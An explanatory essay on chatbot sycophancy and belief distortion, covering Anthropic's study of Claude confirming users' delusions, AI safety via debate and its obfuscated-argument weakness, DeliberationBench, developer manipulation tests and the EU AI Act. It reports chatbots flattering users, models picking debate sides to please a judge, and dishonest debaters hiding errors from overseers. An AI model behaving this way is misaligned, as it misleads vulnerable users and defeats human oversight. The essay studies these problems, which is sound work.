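By the time of Chandra and colleagues' paper, the Human Line Project had collected almost 300 cases of people becoming highly confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. News reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths, and families had filed five wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies. Journalists often call this "AI psychosis", although a person can be overconfident about a theory of physics without being psychotic.

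Sharma and colleagues found similar conversations in Anthropic's own data. To protect privacy, they read Claude's summaries of groups of conversations rather than the conversations themselves. In one group, users said that they were prophets, divine beings or God, and Claude answered with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "you're not crazy". The users then built more elaborate theories on each confirmation. In another group of about 50 conversations, users seemed to have adopted various false beliefs, including that AI systems were conscious and that companies were abusing them. Some of these users ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of these beliefs, and most expressed no regret.

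Whether an AI system could be conscious is disputed, so someone who takes the possibility seriously isn't deluded. But a chatbot's agreement is poor evidence that it is conscious, since a sycophantic chatbot would agree with a user who believed this whether or not it was true.

### How often this happens

The best figures come from the same study, in which Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. In 0.076 per cent of them, or about one in 1,300, Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied invented information in a way that could seriously distort the user's view of reality. In 0.048 per cent, or about one in 2,100, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief. If people have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot that behaves similarly, about 76,000 of them would fall into the first category.

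Sharma and colleagues say that these figures are not precise estimates. Claude classified the conversations, and when something is this rare, even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076 per cent. When the researchers checked the classifier against human judgements, over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale, but this doesn't show how often it was wrong about the rarest cases.

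The study could also have missed cases. It examined conversations one at a time, so it would not have detected a belief that grew over several weeks, or one that a user acted on without telling Claude. The figures do not measure the proportion of *users* affected, since one person might account for dozens of the conversations.

The most common subject of these conversations was what other people were thinking or feeling, for example whether a partner was secretly hostile. Few seem to have been about metaphysics. Claude misled people mostly by endorsing what they already believed, and seldom by inventing facts. In most groups of conversations, the discussion became more extreme as it went on. Users often asked Claude for moral verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and usually accepted its answer. The study found no clear case of a user adopting a moral judgement that conflicted with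 their own values, but such a case would be hard to see in a transcript unless the user later complained.

About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as a mental-health crisis or extreme isolation. The more vulnerable users seemed, the more often their conversations had the potential to mislead them, and the more often there were signs that they had. Both were also more common among users who were emotionally attached to Claude or treated it as an authority.

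### Whether the chatbot is the cause

A sceptic can accept all these reports and still doubt that chatbots caused the beliefs. People developed delusions about secret missions and false universes long before chatbots existed, and those who develop them now will often discuss them with a chatbot. Suppose one adult in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode each year, whatever technology they use. That would be 160,000 people a year among 800 million users. Finding 300 of them who had also spent a lot of time talking to a chatbot would not show that chatbots had caused any extra cases.

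Heavy chatbot use may also be an early symptom of a delusion rather than its cause, since someone becoming delusional may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and spend the night typing. There may be other causes too. Torres, for example, was already taking ketamine, which can itself make the world seem unreal. The correlation with vulnerability is also hard to interpret, because vulnerable people may be easier to mislead or may arrive with more false beliefs for the chatbot to endorse.

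In Claude conversations that users had rated, the potential for distorted beliefs, judgements or actions became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, but Anthropic's data don't show why. Anthropic released new models around then, but the rise was gradual. The mix of people using Claude or rating its answers may also have changed, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with it.

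The sceptical argument is strongest against the claim that a chatbot can create a delusion in a healthy person. But a chatbot could do harm in other ways, by making a passing suspicion last longer, supplying it with detail or recommending something dangerous. Transcripts can provide some evidence of this, because they show who introduced each idea and how the chatbot responded when the user expressed doubt. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, a single conversation strengthened people's belief, so it would be surprising if weeks of agreement never had any effect. However, the participants in those experiments were not in crisis.

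OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update may serve as a natural experiment. If sycophancy causes such beliefs, new cases should have become more common while the update was in use and less common afterwards. But OpenAI withdrew it within the month, so there may have been too few cases to show a difference. An experiment lasting several months would be more informative. Researchers could give volunteers either an ordinary chatbot or one trained to agree less, have them discuss their own speculative ideas with it, and then measure how confident they became and whether they could still state the best objection. This would not require anyone to become deluded, and it would include the much larger number of people who might only become too sure of a theory about consciousness or free will.

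## AI debate, tests for manipulation and legal limits

A chatbot that agrees with its user presents only one side of a question. One remedy is to have a second AI system argue the other side. In *AI debate*, two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides who wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

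"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer, and the judge prefers it. Alice replies that the judge's passport, which the judge had forgotten about, won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and they continue until one side has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind. The judge can see that each point is relevant without having had to think of it.

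The same can happen with the argument that everything people do is selfish because they always do what they want. A reader who missed the mistake may see it as soon as an opponent mentions a mother who wants her child to recover. Irving and his co-authors' central claim is that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

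Debate could also let a judge check claims that are too large to inspect. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two answers must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. She splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds she is making a false claim about a single number, such as that 91 is prime, and the judge can test it. The judge has done about 20 additions and one test instead of a million tests.

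Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle any question in the class PSPACE if the debaters play perfectly and the judge is a fast algorithm. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent, a system can convince the same judge only of answers that have a short, checkable proof. They call the result an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms and real debaters do not play perfectly.

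### Experiments with human judges

The best-known early experiment is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), in which human judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they were not allowed to read. For some judges, two language models that had the text debated each question, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a plausible wrong one, and software marked which of their quotations came from the story. Other judges questioned a single model, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time.

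In another part of the experiment, the models wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. This selection made language-model judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser, but more accurate when they heard a debate. When both sides of a debate used it, the side with the right answer gained more, presumably because the story contained better evidence for that answer.

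*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that most positive findings about debate come from set-ups like this one, in which experimenters handicap the judge by withholding a text. Readers of philosophy usually have the whole argument in front of them but can't tell whether it is any good.

Two later experiments are closer to ordinary persuasion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and chose people so that about half started with a false general belief about the subject. The percentages of right answers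 in the three experiments were:

| | Before debate | After debate | Before one adviser | After one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (stories) | 60 | 88 | 60 | 78 |
| Rahman and colleagues (COVID-19) | 63 | 70 | 61 | 60 |
| Carro and colleagues (science) | 41 | 58 | 51 | 49 |

In the first row, the "before" figure comes from judges who answered without any help.

In 140 of the COVID-19 study's sessions with a single adviser, the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. The judge gave up the right answer in about half of them. When judges held mainstream views, they switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 23 per cent of single-adviser sessions, compared with 9 per cent of debates. Debate's advantage was smaller among sceptics and could be due to chance.

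The improvement in the third row is weak evidence that the debates helped judges find the truth. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so judges who started at 41 per cent would have improved even if the debates had merely confused them into guessing. Only the 8 points above 50 suggest that the debates pointed towards the truth, and with about 90 judges that excess could be due to chance. Another group in the same study provides better evidence. Their accuracy rose from 52 to 63 per cent after they read the debates, and did not improve further when they discussed them with other people.

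Language models were less reliable judges. When Carro and colleagues had models judge the same debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, but a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72 to 48. A reader who lets a small model judge a debate may do worse than she would without the debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four methods of supervising AI systems. Debate did best, but every method failed more often as the supervised system became stronger.

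### Mistakes that neither side can find

In the prime-number debate, Bob wins only because he knows which half contains the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer in which neither debater could find the mistake. They call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

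Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians can prove that it is not prime, but they don't know its factors. The dishonest debater picks a large number X, then claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can show that at least one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to say which. A judge could learn to distrust this trick. The dishonest physics arguments were harder to recognise, because honest arguments about the same questions were also long and depended on many steps.

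A debater can build such an argument without knowing where its mistake is. The debater picks a supporting claim that has about an even chance of being true even if the answer is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. After ten steps, the chance that all these claims are false is only about one in 1,000. The argument has therefore almost certainly reached a true claim, and the mistake lies in an inference from a true claim to a false one.

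Spot checks don't help much when a single mistake could invalidate a long argument. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who examines ten at random will miss it 99 per cent of the time. A sound argument always passes, so passing has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.01. If the argument could fail only by having 100 wrong steps, it would pass about 35 per cent of the time, and the ratio would be about 2.9. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can establish an argument only if it would still hold despite a few mistakes, or is short enough for the debaters to find a mistake.

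With many philosophical arguments for strange conclusions, a critic may be sure that the conclusion is false, as G. E. Moore was when faced with arguments that his finger did not exist, but unable to say which premise is wrong. To the judge of an AI debate, she sounds exactly like a critic who is pretending that a sound argument is flawed.

Barnes and Christiano had more success against simpler tricks that are common in philosophy. One is to use a word ambiguously and later choose whichever meaning is convenient. To counter this, they save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and let the opponent question the copy, which doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. If the copy says that "selfish" means "for one's own benefit" and the debater later needs it to mean "from one's own desires", the judge can see the inconsistency. Another trick is to make true statements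 that together give a false impression. The opponent can then shift the debate to whether those statements support the answer.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution to obfuscated arguments. Alice breaks her argument into smaller claims, and Bob estimates how probable each one is, without having to find the false one. Bob wins unless Alice can then name a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. In the RSA example, Bob can give both claims a middling probability, and Alice can't show that he is wrong about either without factoring the number.

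An honest argument can lose if it needs many exact steps. Bob can doubt each step very slightly, which Alice will struggle to prove wrong, and many small doubts add up to a large one. The method is therefore guaranteed to work for an honest Alice only if she can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. The heap argument would lose under this rule, but a sound argument with the same structure could lose too.

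An earlier version of the paper itself contained a mistake that was hard to find. Its definition of stability made the main theorem wrong, and three of the paper's current authors found and corrected the error.

### Debate without ground truth

We can't calculate a judge's accuracy on a question without knowing the right answer. Theories of debate usually assume that a right answer exists. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), for example, treats our true preferences as a function that is hard for us to compute but easy for an AI. Someone who thinks that people's values are partly unformed, or that ethics has no right answers, would not accept this assumption.

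Human error is another difficulty. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for a person who makes mistakes when checking, but its guarantees require knowing how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Researchers could measure both rates for arithmetic, but they have no way to measure how often a check passes a false claim about personal identity.

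*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether telling the truth is easier than lying when the facts are hard to check. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They took 145 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, and recorded which side each of four language models favoured. The models then debated one another, with a fifth model judging. They won more often when they defended the side they had favoured, which the paper counts as support for the idea that lying is harder.

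That conclusion needs caution because a model can favour a mistaken view. The judge was also a language model, and models tend to agree with one another more than with people, so it may have shared the debaters' views. When another model compared arguments directly, it rated arguments against a debater's favoured view above arguments for it. When debaters could choose a side, they tended to choose the one that suited the judge's described personality, even if it contradicted their earlier answers.

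Debate can still help a judge with the parts of a philosophical argument that she can check. An opponent has a reason to point out false factual premises, invalid steps and ambiguous words, and to mention thought experiments that the first speaker left out. The judge does not need to know the right answer to benefit from this, but the two sides must be about equally able to find appealing arguments. If one conclusion is much easier to make attractive, a debate between equally skilled debaters will favour it whether or not it is true. Both of the answers being debated may also be wrong.

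Researchers could plant an invalid step in a philosophical argument and test whether judges find it more often after a debate than after talking to one adviser. They could also repeat each debate with different debaters and speaking orders to see whether a judge's verdict changes. Even a consistent verdict could be wrong, because everyone involved might share the same mistake.

### Comparing AI influence with public deliberation

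Another approach is to ask whether an AI changes people's minds the way a good process would. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), the standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. In these polls, a random sample of citizens give their opinions, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts with opposing views and then give their opinions again.

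The experiment covered 65 proposals from four earlier American polls. Researchers randomly assigned 4,088 people in the United States to one of 12 topics and one of six leading language models. Three quarters of them discussed their topic with the model, which had no instructions to persuade them, and the rest chatted with it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

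Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain it in conversations with the models, both for American political issues and for questions about how chatbots should behave. The travel group showed no such pattern, so discussing the proposals probably caused it. About 44 per cent of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. The six models had similar effects.

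However, the models did not bring people closer together. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls on American politics, but was about the same after the conversations with models as before. The spread of opinion narrowed in the polls and widened slightly after people talked to a model, though the comparison with the travel group was inconclusive. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

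The benchmark assumes that deliberation changes minds for good reasons. This is plausible because participants hear objections from people who disagree with them, and nobody chooses the conclusion in advance. But the choice of briefing materials and experts can still influence the outcome. In a society where nearly everyone accepts slavery, "balanced" materials might present it as a question about compensation for owners, and participants could become more confident in a terrible view. An AI that argued well against slavery would then score badly. The researchers acknowledge a milder version of this problem, that a model may sometimes influence people better than a poll would.

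A model could also score well on the benchmark by inventing statistics that move people in the same direction as the polls. In their blog post *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt accept that models could be giving faulty arguments or only one side of the story. They recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of whether models leave people better informed. They see a poor score as a reason to investigate, and warn developers against training models to match the polls.

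The researchers hope to replace most of the human participants with simulated ones so that they can test every new model. This would save a great deal of money, but simulated participants have so far predicted poorly which arguments change people's minds.

More than half of the 65 proposals concern how chatbots should behave, and the rest concern public policy. Nobody has published comparable results on free will or personal identity. A deliberative poll on the moral status of animals would be possible, and its briefing materials could include a good deal of biology. The organisers of a poll on personal identity would have to choose which thought experiments to include, and that choice might determine the result.

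### How developers test for manipulation

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, originally listed persuasion as one of four risks to measure before releasing a model. In one test, human raters compared models' replies to posts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView with replies that people had written. OpenAI reported that the raters found replies from models such as o1 more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

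In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's list. It said it would address the risk in other ways, including its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. The revised framework concentrated on severe harms that are measurable and either immediate or impossible to undo. Persuasion fits these criteria poorly because it usually works slowly and people can change their minds again. But it can still do harm gradually over many small conversations, and a company that no longer measures a capability before release has less warning if that capability suddenly improves.

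Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, with a threshold it calls a critical capability level. A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and so cause additional harm on a severe scale.

In the company's later human studies, published in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), about 10,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India talked to a model about public policy, finance or health. The model could use manipulative techniques when told to, and it changed both beliefs and behaviour. Results differed between topics and between countries, so a model that passes a test about health in one country might fail a test about investments in another. How often the model used manipulative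 techniques did not reliably predict how much it influenced people.

That last result suggests that reading transcripts is not enough to detect manipulation. Developers need to count techniques such as guilt trips and false deadlines to measure how the model behaves, and also use a control group to measure its effect on people. Neither method would detect a calm, polite argument with a false premise about consciousness, because the argument contains no obvious manipulative technique and a change of view about consciousness may not affect any decision the researchers measure.

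### What the European ban covers

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Using such a technique is not enough to break the rule. The system must also meet these conditions:

1. Its objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
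2. It causes someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
3. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate rule, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies that break either rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

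The ban probably doesn't apply to a sincere, open argument that happens to be wrong, even if it leads to significant harm. Suppose a philosopher sincerely believes that everyone must give away all the money they don't need for bare necessities, and sets up a public chatbot to argue for this. A woman misses a subtle mistake in the argument, gives away £50,000 and can no longer pay her rent. She would not otherwise have done this. But the chatbot was open about what it was arguing for and gave her reasons she could inspect and reject, and being wrong is not a manipulative or deceptive technique.

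The law might apply if the philosopher had told the chatbot to invent a deadline, or to deny that any serious objections exist. The case is harder if he tests 1,000 versions of the argument and keeps whichever brings in the most money. He may believe every sentence, but he has chosen them for their effect and not their merits. This is manipulative under Michael Klenk's definition, which counts indifference to reasons as manipulation. It is uncertain whether a court would call it a "purposefully manipulative" technique.

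It is also unclear whether the word "purposefully" covers chatbots that have learned to flatter through training on approval. The Act's preamble says that a company need not have intended the significant harm, and the wording covers systems whose *effect* is to distort behaviour. A regulator would still have to show that flattery was a manipulative technique and that it caused a particular harmful decision. That would be difficult if the person's belief had grown over several months of conversation.

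The ban does not cover changes of belief that lead to no harmful decision. If a chatbot persuades someone that she does not survive a night's sleep, she may be badly mistaken, but she has no case if she goes on living as before. This limit is probably wise, because a law against persuading people of false philosophical views would need an official to decide which views are false.

### Waiting and asking for the other side

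Many arguments are covered by neither the law nor developers' tests, so readers need a way to protect themselves while staying open to persuasion. The best-supported measure is to hear the strongest opposing case. The debate experiments support this indirectly, because people judged factual claims better after hearing two sides than after hearing one.

Imagining the opposite result can also help people judge evidence fairly. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had students with strong views on the death penalty read two studies with opposite findings. Telling the students to be fair did not stop them from favouring the study that agreed with them. They showed less of this bias when told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

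When a reader asks for the opposing case, a chatbot that has spent an hour praising her theory may produce a feeble objection, or abandon the theory because she seems to want that. She can instead start a new conversation, present the argument as somebody else's and ask for the best reply to it. It also helps to ask for the best answer to that reply. In Carro and colleagues' debates on moral questions, the judge favoured whichever debater spoke second when that debater could see the other's argument first. The judge was a language model, but people may share this bias.

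The evidence for waiting is more mixed. In a 2020 experiment by Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook, people judged news headlines in a few seconds while trying to remember a pattern, then judged them again with no time limit. The extra time made them less likely to believe false headlines and had little effect on their belief in true ones. But they could compare the headlines with what they knew about the world. Asking philosophers to reflect a little longer did not reduce the effects of order and wording on their answers.

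A longer wait helps in a different way, because the effect of a persuasive conversation usually shrinks over the following weeks and people then act on whatever conviction remains. Waiting doesn't favour true conclusions over false ones, since people forget good arguments as well as bad ones, but it gives them time to find a counterargument or ask a friend who hasn't been talking to the same chatbot. The woman who gave away £50,000 could have given £500 at once and waited a month to decide about the rest.
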